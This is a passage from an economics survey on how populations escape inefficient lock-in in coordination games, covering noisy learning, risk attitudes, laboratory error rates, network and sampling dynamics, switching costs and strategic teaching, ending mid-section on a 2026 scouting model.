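In the extreme case, errors stop completely once people coordinate. Kosfeld (2002), in *Stochastic strategy adjustment in coordination games*, studies an infinite population whose members are more likely to switch to better actions, but never change after successfully coordinating with their neighbours. Both equilibria then last forever, and which one the population is in depends on its history. But if infinitely many players start on the risk-dominant action, however they are scattered, the population ends up coordinating on it.

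If the 99 players followed Kosfeld's rule, they would never escape all-B, because everybody there is coordinated. This is consistent with the models with noise, which require every player to have some chance of erring in every state, but it shows that their conclusion depends on errors by people who are already coordinated with their neighbours. If each such person's error rate were one in a billion, the population would still escape in theory, but in practice it would be as stuck as Kosfeld's.

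### Attitudes to risk

People may also leave the established action because they like the gamble. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff of each action by

(1/r) × ln(average of e^(r × payoff)).

A positive r gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the player is risk-seeking, and a negative r gives extra weight to bad ones. At r = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average.

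In the stag hunt this changes the tipping point from two thirds to (e^(2r) − 1)/(e^(3r) − 1). The new tipping point falls below one half when r exceeds about 0.48, the value at which a player is indifferent between a coin toss for 3 or 0 and the safe payoff of 2 from B. With r above that value and uniform mistakes, a population of such players spends nearly all its time on A in the long run, even though B is risk-dominant in the ordinary sense. The paper proves that risk-seeking also favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium under the logit rule. Risk aversion favours the equilibrium whose action has the higher minimum payoff.

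The pure coordination game is different because A has a higher payoff than B and a worst case as good as B's. All-A is stochastically stable under both kinds of noise, whatever the players' attitude to risk. Risk attitudes still affect how long the move to all-A takes, because they shift the tipping point, which falls from 40 players to 25 with r = 1 and rises to 48 with r = −1.

A population with mixed attitudes to risk can get stuck with some players choosing A and others choosing B. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, give an example in which two A-players earn 4 each, two B-players earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the B-player earns 3 and the A-player nothing. Thirty per cent of players are strongly risk-seeking and choose A once 2 per cent of the population does. The rest are risk-averse and choose A only above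 88 per cent. If the risk-seekers play A and the others play B, nobody wants to change. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 each player would earn if everyone played B, and less than half the 4 each would earn if everyone played A.

Counting mistakes shows that this split can also last. Errors by about 2 per cent of the population are enough to reach the split from all-B, and about 12 per cent from all-A. Leaving it takes errors by at least 28 per cent, so it is the stochastically stable state by Ellison's radius test. In the paper's model, a planner can move the population to all-A by making enough people sufficiently risk-seeking, but changing a few people a lot or many people slightly doesn't work. Neither of these 2026 models has a switching cost.

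### How people err in the laboratory

Experiments might show how people err if theory can't. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks and found that 96 per cent of decisions were best replies to what others had just done. The remaining errors were rarer when they cost more. Some people erred more than others, and error rates varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error, so the errors weren't pure noise. But they showed little sign of clustering in time or place.

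Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report the same 96 per cent, apparently from the same data, and describe the design in detail. Groups of 20 people at a Zurich laboratory chose between red and blue for 150 rounds. Each person had four neighbours on a ring and earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the participants earned a bonus for choosing red and half for choosing blue. They saw only their neighbours' last choices, which made it hard to use a more sophisticated strategy than responding to those choices.

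The estimated logit precision was 1.5 per unit of payoff, with a standard error of 0.02. At this precision, people make an error that lowers their payoff by 1 unit about 18 per cent of the time, by 2 units about 5 per cent of the time, and by 5 units less than once in a thousand times. The errors also changed the outcome when the bonus was 1. Error-free players who started on their preferred colours would have stayed split forever, but each of the three groups soon settled on one colour. With a bonus of 3, all three groups stayed split, as a simulation with logit errors had predicted.

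Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a different pattern in a larger experiment. They ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong with 20 people each. Everyone in a session played against everyone else for 200 rounds, and two groups preferred different actions for everyone to coordinate on. People chose the best reply to the previous round more than 92 per cent of the time, and the error rate fell as the session went on.

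Lim and Neary then tested what the errors depended on. In the pooled data from all sessions, errors were rarer when the best reply paid more, but what the error itself paid made no clear difference. The logit rule requires both effects, and no single session showed both, so they conclude that people didn't follow the rule.

I don't think this settles whether costly errors are rarer, because for a given group and best reply, each extra player choosing the best reply raises its payoff and lowers the other action's. If errors become rarer as the best reply's payoff rises, they also become rarer as the loss from an error grows. The regression can separate the two effects only by comparing different groups or different best replies, and people in those situations may differ in other ways too. The effect of the best reply's payoff also comes almost entirely from one of the three versions of the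 game.

The experiment shows more convincingly that discontented people err more. In the first version of the game, when one action was everyone's best reply, the group that preferred it deviated 2 per cent of the time, and the group that preferred the other action did so 21 per cent of the time. Deviations also came in runs. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just played the best reply deviated 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Some people said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the way things were.

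*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018) combined the two ideas in a model where errors follow the logit rule and people err only towards arrangements they would prefer. The paper's experiments suggested that people's errors have both features. If so, noise helps the 99 players more than the standard models suggest. Everybody on B would prefer to be on A, so people would err towards A, but nobody on A would have a reason to err towards B. The population would then leave all-B and never return, even in the stag hunt, where B is risk-dominant.

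The final outcomes in the Hong Kong experiment don't favour the logit rule. Theory with best replies and uniform mistakes correctly predicts the equilibrium that play eventually reached in all three versions of the game, while theory with logit errors does so in two. But these predictions are for the very long run, and 200 rounds is a short time. In the version where the logit prediction failed, the majority group was also three times as large as the minority, so the majority's preferred action may have prevailed for simpler reasons.

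Errors may not have a stable relationship to payoffs. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) reports an experiment in which people coordinated more often when the payoffs they faced came from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variation in behaviour to cognitive noise, meaning imprecise perception of the game. On this account, β isn't a fixed trait of a person, and an estimate from one experiment may not carry over to another. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* raises a further doubt, because experienced subjects in its experiment coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium although it was risk-dominated, and their reactions to deviations didn't fit the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

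On balance, the evidence suggests that people err less when errors cost more, though not exactly as the logit rule predicts. It is much less clear whether this extends to switching costs, because neither the Zurich nor the Hong Kong experiment charged people for changing action, so all the losses they measured came from the game itself. People might treat a switching fee like any other loss, or they might give it more attention because they have to pay it immediately.

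An experiment could test whether costly mistakes are rarer by having groups settle on B and charging some groups 0.6 to switch. If errors are uniform, the share of people who try A should be the same in both conditions. If errors follow the logit rule with β = 2, the share should fall from 1.8 per cent to about 0.55 per cent with the charge.

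## The view that escape can be quick

Most of the waits calculated so far are longer than the age of the universe, and they grow exponentially with the population. But they describe players who meet everyone, know exactly what share of the population is on A, and rarely err. If any one of these conditions changes, the wait can shrink to a few revisions per player, however many players there are. (If one random player out of 99 reconsiders in each turn, 99 turns make one revision per player on average.)

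### Neighbours on a ring

Ellison arranged the players in a ring. Suppose again that each player plays the pure coordination game with two neighbours, but now switching is free and a player who reconsiders picks the worse action 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose everyone on a ring plays B, and one player switches to A by mistake. A is now the best reply for both neighbours. The player returns to B if they reconsider before either neighbour does, but if a neighbour reconsiders first, that neighbour also switches to A. All three are equally likely to reconsider first, so a single mistake produces a pair of A players with probability two thirds.

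When switching is free, a pair of neighbouring A-players lasts and A spreads from it, as in the earlier ring example. The run of A-players grows by nearly two for each revision per player. Meanwhile, stray switches to A start new runs all round the ring, and about half the ring is on A after roughly five revisions per player. A ring of 99,000 players takes no longer to reach this point than a ring of 99, because it has a thousand times as many places for a run to start. When all 99 players met each other, the expected wait was about 10^25 periods.

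*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) outlines how the 1993 proof works. The proof considers a small stretch of the ring and assumes the worst case for A, in which nobody outside the stretch ever plays it. Even then, everyone in the stretch is very likely to be playing A after some fixed time. The real ring consists of many such stretches, and A-players in one can only make A more likely in the next.

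The ring speeds up only the move to the risk-dominant action. In the stag hunt that action is B, so a population at all-B stays there, and one that has reached all-A soon moves to all-B.

### Which networks are quick

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, asked which other networks behave like the ring. In their model, players follow the logit rule and add up their payoffs over all their links. They found that escape is quick when people are linked only to those near them, on a line, a grid or any similar layout with few dimensions, and slow when links connect people at random.

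A grid shows why. Suppose each player plays the pure coordination game with four nearest neighbours, and a square block of k × k players moves from B to A. The block has 2k(k − 1) links inside it, and each of these now pays 1 more to the players at its ends. It also has 4k links to outsiders, and each of these now pays 2 less. The block's total shortfall is therefore

2 × 4k − 2k(k − 1) = 10k − 2k².

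The shortfall is 8 for a single player, 12 for a block of four or nine, and zero for a block of 25. When players join one at a time, the shortfall along the easiest route peaks at 16, with seven players on A. Under the logit rule the wait depends on this peak, which is the same whether the grid has a hundred players or a million.

In a random network, the number of links between a group and outsiders grows in proportion to the group's size, at least until the group contains a large part of the population. If A's payoff advantage is small, the shortfall keeps growing too, and the wait becomes exponential in the number of players. Montanari and Saberi also studied networks with local links and a few long-range ones. If long-range links become rare quickly enough as distance increases, the wait grows only slowly with the population. Otherwise, it grows exponentially.

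Diseases spread in the opposite way, with long-range links and people with many contacts speeding them up, because one contact is enough to catch an infection. A player adopts A only when enough neighbours have adopted it, and a long-range link usually leads to someone surrounded by B-players.

Montanari and Saberi calculate these waits as the noise shrinks to zero. They count a network as "quick" if the wait doesn't grow sharply with the network's size, but the wait can still be very long. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, note that with extremely little noise, even the first player takes an extremely long time to try A.

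### Noise above a critical level

Kreindler and Young instead kept the noise fixed and found that escape can be quick even when everyone meets everyone. Their players follow the logit rule and reconsider one at a time.

Their argument rests on the population's average motion. Let f(x) be the chance that a player who reconsiders chooses A when a share x of the population is on A. In the pure coordination game this is

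f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(5x − 2))).

The player who reconsiders was already on A with probability x, so the share on A changes, on average, at the rate f(x) − x per revision per player. It rises where f(x) is above x and falls where f(x) is below x. The points where f(x) = x are the solutions of the quantal response equation.

If players are precise, f(x) dips below x at a low share of A-players, which creates a resting point near all-B. The population can leave this point only if chance carries it against the average motion. A larger population follows the average motion more closely, so the wait grows exponentially with population size. If players are noisy enough, f(x) stays above x up to a high share of A-players, and there is no resting point near all-B. The average motion then carries the population to A, and a larger population takes no longer.

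For the pure coordination game, the quantal response equation has already given the threshold, β = 1.38. The initial error rate, which is Kreindler and Young's name for the chance that a player tries A when everyone else is on B, is then 6 per cent. The table gives the time until half of a very large population is on A:

| Precision β | Initial error rate | Revisions per player until half are on A | Share on A once play settles |
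| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.9% | 6 | 94% |
| 1.2 | 8.3% | 9 | 97% |
| 1.3 | 6.9% | 16 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.8% | about 200 million for 99 players, and more for larger populations | 99.7% |

Escape takes longer near the threshold because the share of players on A rises very slowly where f(x) is only slightly above x. At β = 1.3, the gap is only 0.013 when 17 per cent of players are on A.

The critical error rate depends on how much better A is. Kreindler and Young measure this by the payoff gain, which is 50 per cent in the pure coordination game because A's payoff is 3 and B's is 2. They prove that with an initial error rate above about 12 per cent, escape is quick for any positive gain. With less noise, the gain has to pass a threshold. Solving their equations at an initial error rate of 5 per cent gives a threshold of about 74 per cent, so the 50 per cent gain is too small. For gains above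 the threshold, they estimate that escape takes 20 to 50 revisions per player at an initial error rate of about 5 per cent. They note that this is similar to the waits Ellison simulated on the ring.

It is therefore a close question whether real people make enough errors to escape quickly. Quick escape in the pure coordination game requires an initial error rate of 6 per cent, and the Zurich and Hong Kong experiments found rates both above and below that. Near that threshold, a small difference in the error rate changes the wait from weeks to centuries.

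Kreindler and Young show that the noise can come from fixed differences in taste rather than errors. If those differences are distributed in the right way, a large population behaves just as if everyone followed the logit rule. A few people who would use A even if nobody else did could then start the move to A.

Uniform mistakes help a population escape much less than logit mistakes do. If a player's chance of choosing A stays at ε/2 until the tipping point, the population rests at an A-share of ε/2. That resting point disappears only when ε/2 reaches 0.4, which requires players to pick at random 80 per cent of the time. Under the logit rule, every extra A-player makes the next one a little more likely, long before the tipping point.

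In the stag hunt, a quick escape leads away from the better equilibrium, all-A. When everyone is on A, a player who tries B loses only 1. If players try B more than about 4.3 per cent of the time, the resting point near all-A disappears and the population moves to B. Noise never removes the resting point near all-B.

### A bound for every network

Kreindler and Young later showed that enough noise also makes escape quick on networks, including the random ones where Montanari and Saberi found it slow. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2012), each player responds to the share of their own neighbours on A. The population's average motion then depends on who is linked to whom, so no single curve f(x) describes it.

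They deal with this by looking for the worst case. Suppose 20 per cent of all links lead to A-players. Every player might see 20 per cent, or some might see many A-players and others none. The average of f over the players depends on the arrangement, but it can't fall below the highest convex curve that lies on or below f. If this curve is above x for all x up to one half, A spreads on average whatever the network looks like.

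With an initial error rate of at least 5 per cent and a payoff gain above 83 per cent, the condition holds for every network in which nobody is isolated. If the gain is at least 150 per cent, half of the population adopts A in fewer than 80 revisions per player on average. Kreindler and Young give the example of a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice once a week, and choose the best reply nine times out of ten at the start, most will adopt the new technology within seven months.

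For the pure coordination game, the same method gives a critical precision of about 1.30, slightly below the 1.38 for a population where everyone meets everyone. This raises the required initial error rate from 6 to 6.9 per cent. At β = 1, the expected wait is at most 43 revisions per player on any network, weighting players by their number of neighbours, and at most 18 if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

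This is consistent with the result that random networks are slow. Montanari and Saberi's exponential waits apply when A's advantage is small and errors are vanishingly rare, while Kreindler and Young's bounds apply when the advantage and the error rate are both substantial. Between these cases, the time to escape depends on the network. Bounds that hold for any network are useful because outsiders seldom know the network. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) also derive such a bound in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, and add that real networks keep changing as people form and cut links.

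### Replying to a few other people

People rarely know what share of the population has chosen each action. In William Sandholm's 2001 model, each player looks at a few randomly chosen others and chooses the best reply to that sample. He showed that a population can leave the established action faster when each player knows less.

Suppose everyone samples two people in the pure coordination game. If one of them uses A, A yields 1.5 and B yields 1, so the player chooses A. When a share x of people use A, the chance of seeing at least one A-player is 1 − (1 − x)², or x(2 − x), which is greater than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. A therefore gains users on average, however few people use it.

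Someone has to play A first, since a sample from an all-B population contains only B-players. In a large population, a lone A-player is twice as likely to be copied as to give up A, so A dies out about half of the time but otherwise spreads quickly. Starting from one A-player in 99, the average dynamics take about 4.6 revisions per player to bring A to half of the population. If players make mistakes at a small rate, there are always some A-players to copy, and the wait stays bounded however large the population is.

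The size of the sample matters in an irregular way:

| Number of people sampled | A-players needed in the sample | Share above which A gains ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% |
| everyone | 40 of 99 | 40% |

A sample of three makes escape harder than full information does, because the player then follows the majority regardless of A's higher payoff. In general, one A-player in the sample is enough to make the player choose A if the sample size is less than 2 plus the payoff gain. An action that pays four times as much as the established one has a gain of 3, so it would spread from almost no adopters if people sampled up to four others.

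Kreindler and Young combined sampling with the logit rule and found that sampling lowers the payoff gain needed for a quick escape at any given noise level. When few people are on A, a sample with too many A-players raises the chance of choosing A by more than one with too few lowers it. Sampling also makes uniform mistakes more effective at producing escape, because it smooths out the sudden change at the tipping point.

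The number of others each player observes may also vary, and Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015) model it as random in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*. If small samples are common enough, the population moves from almost any starting point to the equilibrium whose action is a best reply even when only a small share of players choose it. In games with more than two actions, the argument can run in stages, each ruling out more actions.

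### When samples differ in size

The population can also get stuck at a mixture of A and B. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, prove that no such mixture can last if everyone uses the same sample size (of at least two), but one often can if some people use small samples and others large ones.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a large population sample two people, and the other 40 per cent know the exact share on A. The well-informed players choose B as long as that share is below 40 per cent. The others choose A with probability x(2 − x). The share on A is then at rest when

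0.6 × x(2 − x) = x, that is, when x = 1/3.

When one third of the players choose A, the well-informed players still prefer B. If the share rises a little, too few of the others choose A to sustain it, and if it falls a little, more than enough do, so the mixture is stable. A few mistakes can move the population from all-B to this mixture, where it stops.

Players earn 1.22 on average in this mixture, compared with 2 at all-B and 3 at all-A. The population has escaped from B, but everyone would have been better off staying there. The population ends up in this mixture when between 37.5 and 50 per cent of players are well informed. If fewer are, it continues to A, and if more are, it stays at B.

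Arigapudi and colleagues argue that small samples can persist even if players learn to take larger ones, because new people keep arriving, as when first-time buyers enter a housing market full of experienced investors. People also tend to trust small samples too much. The result applies to populations large enough that their behavior closely follows its average motion. A small group would eventually leave the mixture by chance.

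### A common test

With the ring, the noisy replies and the small samples, escape is quick because A's share rises on average from the start. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof turned this into a general test. The test uses a measure of how far the population is from its target, such as one half minus the share on A. If the measure falls on average by at least c per revision per player wherever the population is short of the target, the expected wait is at most the measure's initial value divided by c.

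For the pure coordination game at β = 1, the share of players on A rises by at least 0.069 per revision per player until it reaches one half. The test therefore bounds the wait at 0.5/0.069, or about 7.3 revisions per player, and the average motion takes 5.8. The test doesn't require the population to be infinite or the average motion to follow a single curve.

Ellison and colleagues also require that the population leave the target slowly, meaning that its chance of leaving by any fixed date shrinks to zero as the population grows. Reaching A quickly would mean little if the population soon fell back. They call convergence fast only when both conditions hold.

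The right measure is hard to find because, on the ring, the share on A can fall while A is still spreading. Suppose that 80 of the 99 players form a single run of A-players. Over one revision per player, about four of them err towards B, and only about three B-players move to A, two of them at the ends of the run. Ellison and colleagues add the number of players whose best reply is A, which keeps growing in such cases. A weighted sum of this number and the share on A passes the test.

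They also apply the test to a "small world" that neither older method can handle. Players stand on a ring, and each replies to their two neighbours and two people picked at random from the whole population. With payoffs of 3 and 2, A is the best reply if at least two of these four play A. Without mistakes, runs of A-players shrink at the ends, because the last player in a run has only one neighbour on A and may not have another A-player in the random pair. So, unlike on Ellison's ring, A doesn't spread by itself.

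If players choose the worse action more than 6.5 per cent of the time, however, the population quickly reaches A and stays there, and the share still on B is less than one and a half times the error rate. At an error rate of 7 per cent, at least 89.5 per cent of players are on A. The proof deals with the least favourable arrangement for each share of A-players, which is isolated A-players when they are few and a single block when they are many. A rate below 6.5 per cent may also be enough. If all four of the people each player sees were chosen at random, about 5.5 per cent would be enough.

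### Adding a switching cost

None of these results includes a fixed switching cost. The calculation below is original and adds one to the average motion under the logit rule. Players deduct δ from the payoff of changing action, as in the small-noise calculation, where the cost raised the barrier to escape.

Write Δ for A's payoff advantage, 5x − 2. A B-player who reconsiders moves to A with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(δ − Δ))), and an A-player moves to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(δ + Δ))). The population is at rest when as many players move one way as the other, which means that

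ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln[(1 + e^(β(δ + Δ))) / (1 + e^(β(δ − Δ)))].

The left side is the log-odds that a player is on A. With no switching cost, the right side is βΔ, as in quantal response equilibrium. As βδ grows, the right side approaches 2βΔ, so a given payoff difference changes the log-odds by up to twice as much.

This happens because a player who can switch to a better action at no cost almost always does, so a larger advantage barely raises that chance and mainly affects the chance of an error. When switching costs are high, switching in either direction is an error, and A's advantage makes switches to A more common and switches away from A rarer.

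Near all-B, where B is better, the stronger response keeps more players on B. With a switching cost of δ = 0.6, the resting point near all-B vanishes only when β falls below about 1.07, compared with 1.38 without the cost. Players must therefore be noisier for the population to escape quickly. For very high costs, the critical β approaches 0.69, half its value without a cost, but never goes below it.

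| Precision β | Revisions until half are on A, no cost | Revisions until half are on A, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 9 | a few hundred for 99 players, about 10^14 for 1,000 |

At β = 1.2, the switching cost slows escape. Without it, a population of any size needs about nine revisions per player to escape. With it, the population settles with about 8 per cent of players on A, and that share has to reach 28.5 per cent by chance before A takes over. A group of 99 can reach that share fairly soon, but a group of 1,000 practically never does.

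In this game the switching cost has almost the same effect as making players 30 per cent more precise. A lone player who tries A loses 2.6 instead of 2, so the initial error rate at β = 1 falls from 11.9 to 6.9 per cent. Without the cost, the error rate is also 6.9 per cent at β = 1.3, and the wait is about 16 revisions in both cases. The threshold, expressed as an initial error rate, is almost the same with the cost (5.8 per cent) as without it (6.0 per cent). The cost would do little harm if people who faced it still tried A about 6 per cent of the time.

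The cost also blocks the other two quick routes. On the ring, it stops A from spreading once it exceeds the 0.5 that a player at the edge of a run would gain. Players who sample two people face the same calculation. With δ = 0.6 they change action only when both people in the sample are on the other one, so the share on A changes at the rate

x²(1 − x) − x(1 − x)² = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

This is negative when less than half of the population plays A. A could spread from a few players if there were no switching cost, but the cost means that half of the population must play A first.

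Uniform mistakes again give the opposite result for the first part of the escape. With δ = 0.6, the resting point near all-B disappears when players pick at random 56 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent. But a large population then stops at an even split, inside the inertia band, and that mistake rate is not small.

In *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young 2016), players who reconsider switch to a better action only if the gain exceeds a cost drawn at random each time. If each player's cost is independent of the others', a large population can take exponentially long to come near any equilibrium, even in a game with three roles and eight strategies in all. The wait stays bounded if some of the shocks hit many players at once, for instance by making it temporarily unprofitable for every user of a product to leave it. This is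 because independent shocks average out in a large population, while common ones can push it off its average path. But players in this model move only to better actions, and the 99 players on B have none. Common shocks to the switching cost could therefore help a population that is still unsettled, but they can't free one that is already locked in unless something also makes A worth trying.

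## The view that foresight or a temporary push ends lock-in

In the models so far, players have left B by mistake, as an experiment or because enough of the people they saw had already moved. Other economists study deliberate escapes. A player who knows that the others learn from what they see may leave B and accept a temporary loss, then gain once the others follow. Or an outsider, such as a government, may change the payoffs just long enough to move everybody.

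### Teaching at a loss

*Overcoming Inefficient Lock-in in Coordination Games with Sophisticated and Myopic Players* (Masiliūnas, 2019) studies a group in which some players learn and others plan. A player who chooses A earns a high payoff if a critical mass of others also choose A, and nothing otherwise. A player who chooses B always earns a smaller, positive payoff. Everyone has played B so far.

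The myopic players estimate how likely each other player is to choose A by averaging past play, giving less weight to older observations. This rule is called weighted fictitious play. They then choose whichever action looks better at that moment. The sophisticated players know this rule and plan ahead for a fixed stretch of time, each making the best reply to the other sophisticated players' plans. They are too few to reach the critical mass alone, so they can gain only by changing what the myopic players believe. Economists call this strategic teaching.

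Masiliūnas proves that a sophisticated player never does best by going back from A to B. Someone who teaches early and then pauses would do better to pause first and teach later, because recent play weighs more in the others' beliefs. A plan is therefore just a date on which to start teaching. If all the sophisticated players choose the same date, there are three possible kinds of equilibrium:

- **Immediate teaching:** they all move to A at the start, and the myopic players follow later.
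- **Delayed teaching:** they all wait and then move to A together.
- **No teaching:** nobody ever moves, and the lock-in lasts.

The paper's example has two sophisticated and three myopic players. A yields a payoff of 1 if at least three others choose it, and B always yields 0.05. An observation loses four fifths of its weight with each unit of time. The group has played B for 5 units, and the sophisticated players plan 10 units ahead.

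The myopic players move to A once they think each other player has a probability of about 0.249 of choosing it. They switch after 0.43 units of time if both sophisticated players teach, but after 3.22 if only one does, because one teacher among a player's four partners can never raise the estimate above 0.25, which is barely over the threshold. The lone teacher earns nothing for 3.22 units and then 1 per unit, or 6.78 in all, compared with 0.5 for staying on B. Teaching gives a higher payoff even to a player who expects no help, so immediate teaching is the only equilibrium of the three kinds.

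Sophisticated players with a shorter horizon may not teach. Masiliūnas's conditions imply that in this example, not teaching is an equilibrium if they look no more than about 3.4 units ahead, and teaching immediately is an equilibrium if they look at least 0.45 units ahead. Between these limits both equilibria exist, and each sophisticated player wants to teach only if the other does, so the coordination problem among five people becomes one between two.

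A long history of B keeps the myopic players' estimates low, so teaching takes longer and the teachers give up more payoff. In the example, the myopic players forget so fast that this hardly matters. If an observation kept four fifths of its weight per unit of time instead of one fifth, then by the same formula two teachers would wait 0.8 units after a history of B lasting 1 unit, 2.3 after 5 units and 2.8 after 10.

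Adding sophisticated players doesn't always help a group escape lock-in. Myopic players switch sooner when there are more sophisticated ones, but each sophisticated player then has less influence and is more tempted to wait for the others to switch first. The model also assumes that sophisticated players know exactly how many others are sophisticated, which people in real organisations rarely do.

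Masiliūnas reports a 1997 result by Ellison about players who meet in pairs and learn by fictitious play. Adding a single rational player can move them from the inefficient equilibrium to the efficient one, provided that the number of players is fixed and the rational player is patient enough. Both conditions make sense, because a larger group takes longer to convince and the rational player bears the loss in the meantime.

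### Why the learners matter more than the teacher

Masiliūnas's model has no switching cost, so the effects of one described here are this report's own calculations. A teacher incurs the switching cost δ only once, and the gains over a long horizon easily exceed it. But the myopic players must also incur δ to switch, and they compare it with a short-run gain.

Suppose the learners compare the switching cost δ with the gain from one unit of time. In the example, a lone teacher can make A look better than B by at most 0.0008, so any higher switching cost keeps the learners on B forever. It is then an equilibrium for neither sophisticated player to teach, however far ahead they look, because neither can succeed alone. Two teachers still succeed if δ is 0.1, but they need 0.85 units of time instead of 0.43. If δ is above 0.26, two teachers also fail.

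The same happens if five people play the pure coordination game and two of them teach. Each learner comes to expect an even split among the other players, which makes A better by 0.5. The learners would switch to A without a switching cost, but they never do when the cost is δ = 0.6. A teacher who foresees this won't start, so the cost deters teaching mainly by keeping the learners from switching.

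### Rational players who can seldom move

*Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) models a very large population of rational players who meet at random in pairs. Players can change action only at random times. Payoffs drift up and down in small random steps, and in the distant future they could drift far enough to make either action better regardless of what others do.

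Burdzy and colleagues prove that as players' chances to move become more frequent, each player switches to the currently risk-dominant action at the first chance, regardless of what the others are playing. In the pure coordination game, a population on all-B would move to all-A as fast as the players' chances allow. The noisy models of the 1990s select the same equilibrium, but only in the very long run.

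The proof starts from payoffs so favourable to A that everyone would choose it. If payoffs are slightly less favourable, A is still the better choice, because a player who chooses now is stuck with that choice for a while, during which payoffs may drift back and lead others to choose A. The same reasoning then applies to payoffs slightly less favourable still, and so on. A similar argument, starting from payoffs that favour B, extends the range in which players choose B until it meets the range in which they choose A.

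To find where they meet, consider a player choosing exactly at the border, with a share x of the population on A. On average, half of the opponents this player will meet before the next chance to move have already chosen, and a share x of them are on A. The other half will choose later. From the border, the population soon tips one way or the other. It moves towards A at a speed proportional to 1 − x, the share that can still move there, and towards B at a speed proportional to x. Burdzy and colleagues show that the odds of tipping each way match these speeds, so the later choosers play A with probability 1 − x. Overall, the chance of meeting an A-player is

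½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.

This is the coin toss in the definition of risk dominance, and x has dropped out of it.

History matters again if players are impatient and their chances to move stay rare, because they meet the earlier choosers sooner and give them more weight. For payoffs that drift very slowly, the theorem says that players act as if the chance of meeting an A-player were

(k + rx) / (2k + r),

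where k is the number of chances to move per year and r is the interest rate at which they discount the future. In the pure coordination game, players on all-B move to A if this exceeds 2/5 at x = 0, which means that k must be more than 2r. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the population leaves B if people can reconsider more often than once every ten years, and otherwise stays.

The formula also implies that history matters over a range of subsidies and taxes 5r/(2k + r) wide. With one chance to move a year and 5 per cent interest, the width is 0.12, compared with 5 for myopic players who never err. Foresight thus removes nearly all of the hysteresis in this game. But in the stag hunt, rational players with frequent chances to move would leave the better equilibrium for the worse one, because B is risk-dominant.

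Players in this model must wait for chances to move, but they pay no switching cost. A one-off cost matters less to farsighted players, since at 5 per cent interest a cost of 0.6 amounts to 0.03 a year. But drifting payoffs also give them a reason to wait before paying it, as with Dixit's firm. The proof no longer works with a switching cost, because players won't use every chance to move. They may keep an action for a long time even if chances are frequent, so the time over which they must look ahead no longer shrinks to zero. Some dependence on history should return, but the theorems don't show how much.

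### When learning too fast preserves history

Players see the payoffs in Burdzy and colleagues' model, but in *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024) they don't know how good A is. In each period, A's payoff is a fixed but unknown amount plus the share of the population that chose A in the previous period, while B's payoff is known. Players get private signals about the unknown amount, and their estimates improve over time.

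Whether history matters depends on how quickly the estimates improve. Koh and colleagues measure this by the estimates' precision, which is one divided by their variance. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, the population ends up on the risk-dominant action wherever it started. If precision grows faster, the starting point permanently determines the outcome for some payoffs.

Players choose A when their estimate is above a cut-off, and the cut-off moves towards the risk-dominant level in steps. Each step is proportional to the standard deviation of the players' estimates. If the precision of these estimates grows like t^p, the steps shrink like 1/t^(p/2). When p is less than 2, the sum of the steps is infinite, so the cut-off always reaches the risk-dominant level. When p is more than 2, the sum is finite and the cut-off can stop short.

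Disagreement among players starts the escape from lock-in here, as mistakes do in the noisy models. The most optimistic players try A, which raises its payoff in the next period and attracts slightly less optimistic players. If everybody learns the truth quickly, no optimists remain to try A first.

When players receive independent signals of constant quality, their precision grows in proportion to time, so the population's starting point stops affecting the long-run outcome. If players instead swap everything they know with a random partner each period, their precision doubles every period, which is much faster than growth with the square of time. If their first signals are also accurate enough, then for some payoffs this sharing keeps the population on the risk-dominated action permanently.

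One of the paper's numerical examples has the same tipping point as the pure coordination game, 40 per cent, and starts with 20 per cent of players on A. If signals are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, about 42 per cent of players choose A in the first period and 84 per cent in the hundredth. If the standard deviation is 0.01, for more than 200 periods almost nobody chooses A, and then nearly everyone switches to it within about ten. Young attributes this pattern of a long wait and a sudden shift to accumulated mistakes, but in this example it occurs without irrational choices or outside events.

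The paper doesn't include a switching cost, and adding one could make escape from lock-in harder or easier. In the pure coordination game, a myopic player who expects an even split would again refuse to move at a switching cost of 0.6. But optimists who had already moved wouldn't switch back at the first discouraging signal, so A-players could accumulate. Determining which effect is stronger would require a new calculation.

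### Looking before committing

Moving alone is dangerous because the others may not follow. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, removes much of this danger by letting players look before they act. Two players in a stag hunt each prepare an action, then get an imperfect signal of what the other has prepared. If both agree to go ahead, they carry out their plans. If either objects, both start again and lose only time.

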